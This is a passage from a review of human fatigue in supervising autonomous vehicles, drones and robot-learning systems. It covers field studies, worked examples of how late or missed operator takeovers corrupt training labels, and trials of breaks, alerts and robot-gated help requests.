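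Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a simpler tablet, so that the company could run more cars. The NTSB objected that the second person had been able to spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention, and that the tablet made the remaining operator look away from the road. The operator in this crash hadn't touched the tablet for 19 minutes, so the tablet doesn't explain it, but the lack of a second person might, since few people would watch television at work beside a co-worker.

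Supervisors could have discovered the problem earlier, because every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but they seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the others. These figures are a poor guide to how common phone use was, because supervisors usually looked at video only after someone reported a possible violation and kept records only if they found one. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

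Uber later went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the supervisor a report. New rules limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two. The crash happened after 39 minutes, so those limits would not have prevented it, but the second person or the chime might have.

### Waymo's programme for test drivers

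In the early years of Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, volunteer test drivers often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue even when the company had told them to pay attention, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022). Waymo concluded that the safest solution was a car that never needs a person to take over. It still needed test drivers while developing one, and in 2022 it urged the whole industry to adopt a programme for managing their fatigue.

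The programme combines cameras that monitor the driver, training in recognising fatigue, and frequent breaks. Drivers also assess their own fatigue before, during and after a shift. During long quiet periods, they may get a small task, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel, to check their reactions and thinking. Axios gives no figures on how quickly drivers responded or how their alertness changed during a shift.

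The button is a good way to get such figures because it works like a reaction test that drivers can take without stopping work. A few hundred drivers pressing it several times an hour would show how response times change over a shift. But the test measures how people respond to a prompt, so while a fast press is good evidence that a driver is awake, it is rather weak evidence that the driver is watching the road. The operator in Tempe also responded to a prompt, and then failed to notice a pedestrian.

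### Drone crews on 12-hour shifts

Military drone crews work much longer than any of the people in the experiments. In one US special operations squadron flying MQ-9 Reapers, a staff shortage had lengthened shifts from 8 hours to 12, worked five days in a row. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, surveyed 34 pilots and 38 sensor operators from this squadron before and after missions, and interviewed crew members during breaks.

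Before missions, people were already at least moderately fatigued in more than half of the answers. After missions, 62 percent of pilots' answers and 38 percent of sensor operators' ranged from very to extremely fatigued. The share who felt sleepy rose from 30 to 48 percent among pilots and from 16 to 38 percent among sensor operators.

These percentages don't come from a fixed group of people. They are consistent with about 64 questionnaires before missions and 47 afterwards for each job, so some people answered on several days and about a quarter of the later questionnaires are missing. Scheiman and colleagues had limited access to the classified work areas, which reduced the number of replies after missions. If the most exhausted people went home without answering, the true increase was larger than the reported one.

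The crews also rated how well they could do their job at different points in a shift, on a scale from −3 (their worst) to +3 (their best), with 0 as their average. Each figure in the table is the mean of 35 answers.

| Shift | Start | Hour 3 | Hour 6 | Hour 9 | Hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.66 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.06 |
| Evening | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.20 | −0.66 | −1.49 |

From the third hour to the twelfth, the ratings fell by 2.9 points on the morning shift and 3.1 on the evening shift. If the body clock were the main cause, the evening crews, who worked into the night, should have reported a much steeper fall. The similar declines suggest that shift length itself matters, or that crews on both shifts believe it does.

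We can't rule out the second explanation, because the crews rated their ability at different times in a single questionnaire item, not as the hours passed. Their answers may partly describe what people expect of a 12-hour shift. They also knew their leaders wanted to learn about the effects of the longer shifts, so anyone who disliked those shifts had a reason to stress the decline. Scheiman and colleagues recommend going back to 8 hours, but they had no 8-hour group for comparison and didn't measure actual performance.

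The report also contains an error in a second table, which gives +3 as the most common rating at the end of the evening shift. This would suggest that people were then at their best. It is impossible if the mean is −1.49, because the mean of 35 answers could not be below about −0.74 if +3 were the most common. Someone probably left out a minus sign.

The crews said they performed best three hours into the shift, long after people in most vigilance experiments have started to miss signals. They may need time to settle into a mission, or they may not notice a modest early decline in their performance. If robot operators also miss such a decline, those who decide when to take a break could take it too late.

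The interviews support more than one explanation of fatigue. Crew members noticed it during lulls, especially on missions that mostly involved watching people or places on a screen, and felt a rush of adrenaline at critical moments, which fits the underload theory. But their fatigue also grew during the week and was worst on the fourth long shift in a row, and in about 40 percent of answers before missions, they reported six hours of sleep or less. Robot operators with normal hours would have less sleep-related fatigue, so the drone ratings probably overstate how fast they would decline.

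Other drone surveys are less useful for studying single sessions. In a Pentagon study reported by WRVO (2011), 29 percent of the drone pilots who responded were burned out and highly fatigued, but burnout develops over months. Civil drone pilots may fly for much shorter periods. Most respondents to a market survey by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, expected delivery flights to average half an hour or less and air taxi flights an hour or less. But a pilot who flies eight deliveries in a row could still watch a screen for most of four hours.

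### People who train robots for a living

Training robots has recently become a job in its own right. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores as a robot puppeteer. He can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, which is up to 480 cups if each takes a minute, including the reset.

*Circuit training* (Ruwitch, 2026) also describes people doing hours of repetitive work to create training data in China, where humanoid robots are an economic priority. *Uno de los trabajos del futuro en China* (Parolari, 2026) reports that operators in Shenzhen wear virtual-reality goggles, body sensors and touch-feedback gloves while they steer humanoids through folding clothes, restocking shelves or factory work. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) describes companies mobilising large populations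 to collect data for robots.

Much of this work is demonstration rather than supervision. The person controls every step, so there are no delayed takeovers or missed robot failures. Pouring the same cup all day is as monotonous as watching a nearly perfect robot, but it also requires constant steering. These two conditions usually occur separately, so here passive and active fatigue could build up together. Someone who only steps in occasionally would have less tired arms but might be just as bored.

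Attention lapses also have different consequences when operators control a robot with their own bodies. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, mentions accidents in which operators forgot that they were controlling a robot and suddenly moved in a way it couldn't handle. An operator with a desktop controller can let go and look away without moving the robot, but an operator in a sensor suit may move it just by scratching an itch.

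Potter also describes factories full of people whose only job is to steer robots. He understands that only a fraction of the data they collect is useful for training, which he attributes partly to clumsy controls. Operator fatigue may also contribute, but the overall fraction can't show how much. A reporter's visit can establish the hours and the equipment, but not whether operators perform worse after hundreds of repetitions.

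Remote supervision of shop robots is closer to robot-gated supervision, because one person can watch many robots and step in when one gets stuck. How busy that person is depends on the number of robots, N, how many times an hour each one needs help, r, and how many minutes the help takes, d:

share of time spent helping = N × r × d / 60

An operator supervising 20 robots that each need 90 seconds of help once an hour is busy half of the time. With 5 robots, the operator is busy 12.5 percent of the time and mostly waits. In a training session, the operator usually has less to do as the robot improves. A company can instead assign each operator more robots as they improve, so the operator may never get a quiet period.

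Takeover times from such a job would be hard to interpret. With 20 robots, if the calls come at random, nearly half of them arrive while the operator is already helping another robot. A robot may therefore wait 80 seconds for help even when the operator is alert. To detect fatigue, the company would have to time each response from the moment the operator was free to respond.

### Rules of thumb from vendors

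Companies that collect robot data have started to publish advice on breaks. SVRC, which sells data collection services, recommends 45 minutes of work followed by 15 of rest for picking up and placing varied objects. In *Why Operator Fatigue Is a Data Quality Problem*, it also writes that research "consistently shows" success rates 15 to 25 percent lower in the third and fourth hours of continuous work than in the first. It adds that operators feel tired but don't realise how much worse they are performing.

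SVRC cites no study for these claims, and its figures are ambiguous. An operator's success rate of 80 percent would fall to between 60 and 68 percent if the drop is relative, or to between 55 and 65 percent if it is in percentage points. NASA's similar advice to rotate rover drivers after three hours is based on seven people's reaction times, so it doesn't show how success rates change.

Advice on breaks varies widely, even between companies doing comparable work. The table compares SVRC's schedule with Uber's rules for its test drivers.

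| Work | Longest stretch before a break | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test driving, before the crash | 4.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Uber test driving, after the crash | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| SVRC, simple picking | 60 minutes | 6 hours |
| SVRC, varied picking and placing | 45 minutes | 5 hours |
| SVRC, assembly with contact | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| SVRC, dexterous tasks | 25 minutes | 3 hours |

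Uber's old rules also recommended a 20-minute break after every 2.5 hours. The longest permitted stretch in the table is still more than ten times the shortest. Some of that range reflects real differences between driving and delicate handwork, but the two sets of Uber rules would probably be more similar if good measurements existed.

SVRC's schedule gives the shortest stretches to the hardest tasks, which makes sense if steering tires people. Supervision may need the opposite, because attention drifts during easy, repetitive stretches. A 45-minute block could also be too long for quiet watching. In the four-hour drone simulation with US soldiers, the whole decline in performance occurred within that time.

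SVRC also suggests basing breaks on the operator's own results, with a break when the success rate falls more than 10 percentage points below its peak for the session. This is more sensible than a fixed timetable, but it needs a lot of attempts. Suppose an operator's underlying success rate stays at 80 percent all day and a supervisor checks the results of each batch of 20 attempts. The best of the first four checks will be about 89 percent on average, just by chance, and the fifth will have about a one in three chance of triggering a break. An unnecessary break does little harm, but a company that counted these alarms as fatigue would often record it in operators who weren't tired.

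Data-collection companies could settle much of this with records they probably already keep, since robot recordings normally have time stamps. But they publish few session logs, and a simple average by hour could mislead. Suppose ten operators start a shift, five with a success rate of 90 percent and five with 70 percent. By the fourth hour, the weaker five have gone home and the other five have each dropped by 10 points. The average is 80 percent in both the first and fourth hours, and the decline appears only when the remaining operators' fourth-hour rates are compared with their own first-hour rates.

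## Estimating what a tired operator does to the training data

How much a tired operator harms the robot's training depends on how the training program turns takeovers into data labels, so an hourly record of the operator's performance isn't enough to estimate the harm.

### How a takeover becomes a label

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm at work and the robot learns from the recordings. Sirius sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: demonstrations, corrections, robot steps just before a takeover, and ordinary robot steps. It then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving each step a weight that depends on its class:

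weight = target share / actual share

The target share is 50 percent for corrections and zero for steps just before a takeover, so the policy learns nothing from those steps. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps get the rest. Suppose the data consist of 10 percent demonstrations, 10 percent corrections, 5 percent steps just before a takeover and 75 percent ordinary robot steps. A correction step then has a weight of 0.50/0.10 = 5, and an ordinary robot step has a weight of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53.

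Liu and colleagues treated the 15 steps before each operator intervention differently from ordinary steps. They chose 15 because their operator took about two seconds on average to react, which is roughly 15 robot actions. The policy did worse when they treated these steps as ordinary ones. But each task had only one operator, and the window stayed at 15 steps however long that person had been working.

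These labels are rough even when the operator is alert, because some of the steps before a takeover are good and some of the operator's own steps are bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as hints, giving the robot a bonus for actions like the operator's. Their method also stops the bonus from raising the value of the steps before the takeover. Otherwise, the robot could learn to get into trouble because the operator usually rescues it.

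### Late takeovers and missed corrections

When an operator takes over late in Sirius, any bad steps from before the 15-step window leading up to the takeover count as ordinary robot behaviour. The correction also starts from a worse position, so the robot learns how to recover from a serious mistake but not how to avoid it.

Zhu and colleagues measured the second effect separately. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, which doesn't train on the robot's own steps, so wrong labels on those steps couldn't affect the result. The datasets were the same size, and a trained program acted as the expert. The humanoid's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Its reward was about a fifth lower with long delays than with short ones, even though the expert corrected just as skilfully. A tired person might also make worse corrections.

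A missed correction is harder to classify in Sirius, because Liu and colleagues assume that the operator always rescues the attempt and that the data contain only successes. If the operator lets a part fall and then picks it up, the program records a very late takeover. If the attempt fails outright, the program must either discard the recording or treat the whole failure as ordinary behaviour.

Labels do more harm when the program uses them as rewards or penalties. The method of Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues treats steps without a takeover as good. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a simulated car with a human expert, and the car crashed or left the road in every highway test. They blame late takeovers for making the method's estimates too optimistic. Marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad also worked poorly, because many of them were harmless.

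*HAIM-DRL* (2024) describes another failure of this kind. When every takeover carried the same penalty, a simulated car learned not to move. The paper suggests badly timed takeovers as a possible cause. A simpler explanation is that the operator has no reason to take over a stationary car, so the car avoids the penalty by staying still.

### A worked session

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot acts 10 times a second and starts to fail 20 times an hour for three hours. As the operator tires, they detect 95 percent of failures in the first hour, 90 percent in the second and 85 percent in the third, and their takeover time rises from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. The program marks only the last second before each takeover as poor.

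| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Takeovers | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Bad steps before takeovers | 190 | 270 | 340 |
| Bad steps marked as poor | 190 | 180 | 170 |
| Bad steps that pass as acceptable | 0 | 90 | 170 |

In the third hour, for example, each of the 17 takeovers follows 20 bad steps. The program marks only 10 of them, so 170 bad steps go unmarked.

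If each missed failure lasts three seconds and the program keeps the recordings, the missed failures also add 30 unmarked bad steps in the first hour, 60 in the second and 90 in the third. The program then recognises 86 percent of the bad steps in the first hour, 55 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third.

The unmarked steps are only 0.4 percent of the total (440 of 108,000). But they all come from situations in which the robot tends to fail, where good examples are probably scarce.

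Clumsy corrections could easily do more harm than these mislabelled steps. With the weights from the earlier example, one correction step counts as much as about nine ordinary robot steps. Suppose each of the 17 corrections in the third hour lasts three seconds and a tenth of their steps are clumsy. That gives 51 clumsy steps with a total weight of 255, compared with 139 for the 260 unmarked bad steps from the same hour.

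A two-second window would catch every bad step before a takeover, but it would also mark 190 good steps as poor in the first hour and 90 in the second. Sirius can tolerate this because it only ignores those steps. A program that penalises them would teach the robot to avoid 280 harmless actions.

Lengthening the window as the operator slows down would be better, but this requires knowing how late each takeover was. Zhu and colleagues asked their human expert to rate this from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). With these ratings, the simulated car travelled an average of 928 units along the highway under their method, compared with 706 when they used rough preset values. The expert can give the ratings after all the data are collected, so a tired operator could rest first.

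### When the robot improves

Now suppose the robot's failures fall from 30 to 20 to 10 an hour, and everything else stays the same.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected misses | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Misses per 100 failures | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Bad steps before takeovers that pass as acceptable | 0 | 90 | 85 |

The operator misses as many failures in the third hour as in the first, but the miss rate has tripled because there are only a third as many failures. A count of misses alone would not show this drop in reliability, so logs have to include misses per failure.

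Unnecessary corrections can hide part of the rise in the miss rate. If the operator makes five unnecessary corrections in the third hour and the log records every takeover as a caught failure, the miss rate appears to be 1.5/15, or 10 percent, when it is actually 15 percent.

Some apparent misses are also deliberate. In Zhao, Jin and colleagues' *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), operators had instructions not to intervene the first time the robot went badly off course, and to let it explore until the attempt timed out. If the robot went off course twice in the same place, they were to step in earlier on the next attempt. Counting the first attempt as a miss would treat following instructions as an operator error.

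Even a correct miss rate from one session is very uncertain. With 10 failures in an hour, an operator who misses 15 percent on average has a 20 percent chance of missing none, while one who misses 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. Researchers would need to pool many sessions to get a reliable estimate. They also can't yet replace the invented rates with measured ones, because the Yale participants, the best-studied group, missed fewer failures as their short session went on.

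### A model of fatigue for sharing out work

The worked session treats the operator's decline as given. A more ambitious approach is to predict it and assign work accordingly. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, do this for image classification, where a program either labels each image itself or passes it to a person. Their model, FALCON, assumes that the person's accuracy depends on *n*, the number of images the person has already labelled:

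w(n) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)(n/p)² up to n = p

w(n) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + exp[k(n − m)]) after that

Accuracy starts at w₀ and rises to a peak of w₁ after *p* images as the person warms up. It then falls along an S-shaped curve toward a floor of w₂. The decline is steepest around image *m*, and *k* sets how sudden it is.

One of the paper's example curves has w₀ = 0.9, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.7 and k = 0.1. In a session of 200 images, *p* is 10 and *m* is 75. Accuracy rises from 90 to 100 percent over the first 10 images and is still 98 percent after 50. It then drops to 85 percent after 75 images and 72 percent after 100. In most vigilance experiments, by contrast, performance falls fastest near the start and then levels off.

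FALCON learns by trial and error when to pass an image to the person, with penalties for using the person more or less than a set budget specifies. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four older methods that assume constant human accuracy. The table shows roughly the average accuracy, in percent, across all ways of dividing the work between person and program. They tested each method on the same kind of fatigue it had trained on.

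| Simulated person | FALCON | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage grows with fatigue, as expected. But the simulated people tire according to the same equation that FALCON trains on, so the results show only that the method works if the equation is right. Zhang and colleagues partly checked this using a curve from real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but the image labellers were again simulated.

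### Do its assumptions hold for robot operators?

FALCON assumes that only the tasks a person receives are tiring. That is reasonable if the person can look away while the program labels images, but not in human-gated supervision. An hour of watching flawless insertions would add nothing to *n*, even though monitoring alone can make people sleepy.

A simple extension would count watching as well:

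load = minutes of steering + g × minutes of watching

With *g* = 0, only corrections are tiring, as FALCON assumes. With *g* = 1, load equals time on task. If one operator steers for 60 minutes of a two-hour session and another for 10, their loads are 60 and 10 when *g* = 0, but both are 120 when *g* = 1. Researchers could estimate *g* by staging identical failures for both operators at the end of the session. If the operator who mostly watched did worse, *g* would be above 1, and underload would be a bigger problem than steering.

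FALCON also assumes that people recover between sessions but not noticeably within them, which Zhang and colleagues present as a simplification. The assumption is probably harmless for their sessions of 100 or 200 images, which would take about 17 minutes at most at five seconds per image. It is hard to defend for a three-hour session, given how well Mackworth's participants recovered during a break.

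*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a program that tracks whether a person's recent answers were right, without choosing an accuracy curve in advance. It can therefore detect both a decline and a recovery after lunch. The program outperformed standard methods in tests on simulated people whose accuracy followed curves from real image labellers.

Mou and colleagues found nine real labellers who passed the attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second. Attention checks can therefore miss a decline. The finding doesn't show that a decline is typical, because the researchers were looking for people who got worse.

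The approach suits a busy robot operator better than a bored one, because the program updates its estimate of the operator's performance only when it hands over a case. If an operator made a good correction 20 minutes ago and has had nothing to do since, the estimate still reflects that correction, even if the operator is now half asleep.

### Scheduling work around the operator

Earlier researchers did include recovery. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe an operator by a single number *x*, which measures how busy the person has recently been:

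dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

Here *b* is 1 while the person works and 0 while idle, and τ sets how quickly the past stops affecting *x*. If τ is 30 minutes, *x* rises from 0 to 0.86 during an hour of continuous work, then falls to 0.44 after 20 minutes of rest, whereas FALCON's count would not fall.

The time a task takes depends on *x*. An earlier experiment by Savla and Frazzoli found a U-shaped relationship, in which people were slow when they had been either very busy or nearly idle. They proved that assigning a new task only when *x* is below a certain threshold lets the operator keep up with the highest possible rate of incoming tasks.

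Rest can increase output. Suppose an operator takes 60 seconds per task when working without pause, but only 30 seconds when busy two-thirds of the time. With a 15-second rest after each task, the operator completes 80 tasks an hour instead of 60.

The threshold protects people from overload but doesn't help when they have too little to do. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) sets a lower limit on *x* as well as an upper one. The lower limit works if the scheduler has tasks in reserve, but a nearly trained robot doesn't provide them.

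These models also leave out slow changes over a long shift. If an operator is busy half the time, *x* settles near 0.5 within a few multiples of τ, and the model predicts the same performance in the fourth hour as in the second. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) leaves fatigue and the sleep cycle out of its short-term scheduling because they change over hours, while the operator's decisions take seconds. To cover a long session, a model would need both a state that recovers within minutes and one that builds up over hours.

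This kind of scheduling requires tasks that can wait. A robot stuck in front of a shelf can wait until *x* has fallen, but the operator has to respond immediately to a part slipping out of a gripper. Human-gated supervision has no queue, so the operator can rest only if the robot stops or someone else takes over.

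## Tests of breaks, alerts and lighter monitoring

How long the benefit of a break lasts matters if operators can rest only when the robot stops or someone else takes over. Researchers have also tried to keep people attentive without breaks by prompting them with sounds, giving them more of the work, or having the robot alert them when it needs help. Few of the trials lasted as long as a robot training run, and most used tasks other than correcting a robot.

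### Rest breaks and rotation

In an experiment at the National University of Singapore, 71 people listened to a tone every three seconds and clicked if it became quieter at the very end, as a quarter of the tones did. They worked for three blocks of 15 minutes and rested for 1, 5 or 10 minutes between blocks. Their estimated reaction time was 501 milliseconds just before the first break and 448 just after it. The second break cut it from 498 to 459.

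Ten-minute breaks improved reaction times the most at first, but people then slowed down again more quickly. On average, they returned to their pre-break speed within five to seven minutes, however long they had rested. This is a rough estimate because it comes from straight lines fitted to each person's reaction times, and people varied a lot. Break length made no difference to how many of the quieter tones they detected.

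Breaks may have a longer effect in real shifts. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work, and cites two studies in which attention improved only for the first half hour after a break. If the same is true of robot operators, a break every two hours would improve attention for a quarter of their working time, and a break every 45 minutes would improve it for two-thirds.

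IOGP's *Fatigue Sheet Breaks* (2019), guidance from an oil and gas industry association, suggests a five-minute break every hour plus a half-hour lunch for people who sit and monitor. For repetitive industrial work with a higher risk of injury, it suggests 15 minutes after every two hours. Neither figure comes from a trial on robot operators, but it makes sense to treat monitoring and physical work differently. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of very short breaks, found that their effect on performance depended on how long they lasted and what people had been doing beforehand.

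Rotation gives operators a different task instead of a rest. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) had 266 students watch a screen for ovals that appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of the usual 20. After nearly two minutes, some students rested for about the same length of time, some watched for a letter instead, and the others carried on. Then they all watched for ovals again. The table shows how their performance changed from before this middle period to after it.

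| During the interruption | Response time (milliseconds) | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | +18 | +0.016 |
| Watched for a letter | +33 | −0.024 |
| Carried on | +70 | −0.025 |

Switching to another watching task limited the slowdown but did not help accuracy. An operator who moves from one robot to a similar one may therefore get little relief. But the experiment took about five minutes, so it is weak evidence about the third hour of a session, when NASA's researchers wanted rover drivers to change over.

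When operators rotate, a new one can take over a robot arm between attempts, so the handover itself should be quick. But for the first few minutes, the new operator may step in too early because they don't yet know which of the policy's wobbles correct themselves.

### Timed alerts

The runner-up in Hart's drone experiment was often distracted but kept looking back at his screen. This led Mkrtchyan and colleagues to test whether a sound could get other people to do the same. Nine students each supervised the simulated drones for two four-hour sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without, in varying order. The alert was a pattern of four doorbell-like chimes in the student's headphones. The number of alerts rose and fell in a regular cycle that the researchers had set in advance, so the alerts gave no information about the mission.

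The alerts made no significant difference to the students' attention, workload or scores, and average scores were slightly lower with them. The chimes confused some students who had already been using the controls for a while. There was also little inattention to fix, because these students gave the mission their full attention 64 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent in Hart's experiment.

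The alerts may have helped the most distracted student. His attention rose and fell with the number of chimes, and he scored above the group's average in the session with alerts and below it in the session without them. But his score was lower with the alerts than without them, perhaps because the session with alerts was his first. He was also the only one of nine people whose attention varied with the number of chimes, and with nine tests there is a 37 percent chance of at least one significant result even if the alerts did nothing.

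Experience had a clearer effect. In their second session, the students' full attention fell to 58 percent, and several said they no longer needed to watch as much to feel that the mission was going well.

A chime that carries no information may be too weak to keep operators attentive. Helton and Russell (2012) tested this kind of prompt in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* and found that a brief interruption without a chance to rest was not enough to prevent the decline in vigilance. Mackworth's telephone call did help, but it came once, as a surprise, with a message to try harder. A chime that sounds only when the operator has looked away, like the one Uber installed after its crash, would at least not bother people who are already watching.

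### Automation that responds to the operator

A machine can also give people more to do when their attention drops. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested this in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019) with 14 professional air traffic controllers, who supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions. In one session, the automation stayed at its highest level and resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. In the other, a program checked the controller's EEG every five minutes. If vigilance had been mostly low, the program handed over some of the work, and the controller had to accept incoming aircraft, resolve conflicts and answer questions about the traffic. The display also highlighted aircraft that the controller hadn't looked at for a while. When vigilance recovered, the automation took the work back.

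The average vigilance score, from 0 (low) to 1 (high), was 0.42 with fixed automation and 0.51 with adaptive automation. The program classified vigilance as low 60 percent of the time with fixed automation and 39 percent of the time with adaptive automation. From the first five minutes to the last five, the score fell by 49.9 percent with fixed automation and by 21.4 percent with adaptive automation.

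It is unknown whether the controllers did their job any better. Di Flumeri and colleagues mention support from performance measures in the abstract, but explain in the discussion that they couldn't measure performance because the automation left the controllers with no tasks to score. The nearest substitute is how soon controllers looked at a new aircraft, and they did so slightly sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045).

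Even the vigilance score is hard to interpret. To train the program, the researchers recorded each controller for 15 minutes and labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. The program learned to tell the early minutes of a recording from the late ones, and it could have used any signal that drifts with time. Controllers were also doing a different job when the automation was low, and handling traffic may change brain activity without making people better prepared for a surprise.

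Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also had no comparison in which the extra work came at random times. The benefit could therefore come entirely from having more to do, in which case the EEG is unnecessary. Giving each controller the switching times recorded from another controller would be a simple way to test this.

The equivalent in robot supervision would be to have a drowsy operator steer a few attempts by hand, which would also produce fresh demonstrations. Researchers would have to keep these demonstrations separate from the usual corrections, since long corrections made HIL-SERL's training unstable. They should also choose easy attempts, because the most disengaged people in Boyer and colleagues' missile-defence task did worst when a demanding job suddenly arrived.

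### Robots that call for help

Robot-gated supervision is another way to lighten the job, and *ThriftyDAgger* shows how a robot can decide when to call. It starts from about 30 demonstrations and then works as follows:

1. The program trains five copies of the policy on different samples of the data. If they propose very different actions in some situation, that situation is probably unfamiliar. The program uses the amount of disagreement as a novelty score.
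2. Another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from where it is. Risk is 1 minus this estimate. It can be high in familiar places, such as just above the peg that a ring has to fit over.
3. The operator sets an intervention budget, for example 1 percent of steps. The program then puts each threshold at the level that only the top 1 percent of recent situations exceed.
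4. The robot calls the operator if either score passes its threshold:

   novelty > δ or risk > β

5. The operator keeps control until the robot's proposed actions nearly match the operator's own and risk has dropped below its median.

Novelty and risk can each trigger a call, so the total can exceed the budget. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the budget was 1 percent, but novelty triggered calls at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent.

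In the user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots doing this task. With three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime alerted them. With HG-DAgger, which is human-gated, they watched all three robots instead of playing.

| Method | Takeovers | Successful attempts | Card pairs found | Minutes steering | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | 8.9 | 13.2 |
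| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 6.1 | 10.4 |

People got the most done with ThriftyDAgger, and they reported less mental demand and frustration with it and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. SafeDAgger frustrated them because it kept interrupting the game and seemed to request help in very similar situations.

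The study shows little about fatigue. Each condition lasted 10 to 13 minutes, and people gave their ratings only after finishing all four. Even with ThriftyDAgger, they steered for more than half the time, so nobody waited long for a request to take over. Watching three robots at once is also harder than watching one, which puts the human-gated method at a disadvantage.

Each call has a cost beyond the steering itself, because the operator has to drop another task and work out what the robot is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include this cost in their formula for the operator's burden:

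burden = L × C + D

The burden is C × L + D, where C is the number of times control changes hands, L is the time each change takes, and D is the time spent steering, with time measured in robot actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20, because control changes hands twice per takeover. Two takeovers of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If each change takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40.

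LazyDAgger makes takeovers fewer and longer. It calls the operator when the robot's proposed action differs too much from the operator's, and returns control only once the difference is well below that threshold. On three simulated tasks, it changed control 60 percent less often on average than SafeDAgger. The supervisors were programs, though, so the tests did not measure how long a person takes to switch. On two of the three tasks, LazyDAgger reduced the total burden only if a change of control took longer than about four or eight actions, depending on the task.

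L probably grows as an operator tires. If it rises from 5 to 8 in the example, the burden of ten short takeovers grows by 60 and that of two long ones by 12. Making fewer calls would then help more late in a session. But fewer calls can mean more steering. In the ring task, the operator controlled about 44 steps per successful training attempt with ThriftyDAgger, compared with about 20 with HG-DAgger. An operator with sore arms might therefore prefer shorter, more frequent calls.

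### When a program makes the corrections

Some programs try to correct the robot before anyone has to. *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of UniIntervene++, estimates how close the robot is to success, V, and compares its recent progress with an expected rate, ε:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ(ε − ΔV)

ΔV is the progress made in one step, and γ gives older steps less weight. If the risk gets too high, the program finds a similar past failure in its memory and steers the arm toward a good position that followed that failure.

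Across five real tasks, this cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3 percent with HIL-SERL to 14.6 percent, or from about 21 to 9 minutes of steering per hour of robot operation. The trained robot's success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent. The researchers didn't measure how long the person had to watch. They acknowledge that the program may step in too early or too late and that rare or unsafe failures still need a person.

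The formula suggests that alerts could come late when V is high. Ignoring γ, if the robot makes no progress for five steps when the expected rate is 0.02 per step, risk is 0.07 at a V of 0.3 but only 0.01 at a V of 0.9. A memory card that jams just before it clicks into place could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that never reaches the slot.

*UniIntervene++* reduces the person's role much further, but keeps them as an "external safety backstop". In its longest training run, which took 131 minutes on a ring-transfer task, a person controlled the robot for 0.30 percent of steps, or about 24 seconds. Most human takeovers came early in training, when the robot was most likely to do something unsafe, so a backstop operator would have almost nothing to do in the second hour.

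### Fewer interventions or less watching?

Such a program reduces the strain on the operator's arms, but it may make monitoring harder if someone must still watch. Failures that need a person become rarer, which makes people worse at noticing them. The remaining failures may also be subtler, because the program has already dealt with those it could recognise.

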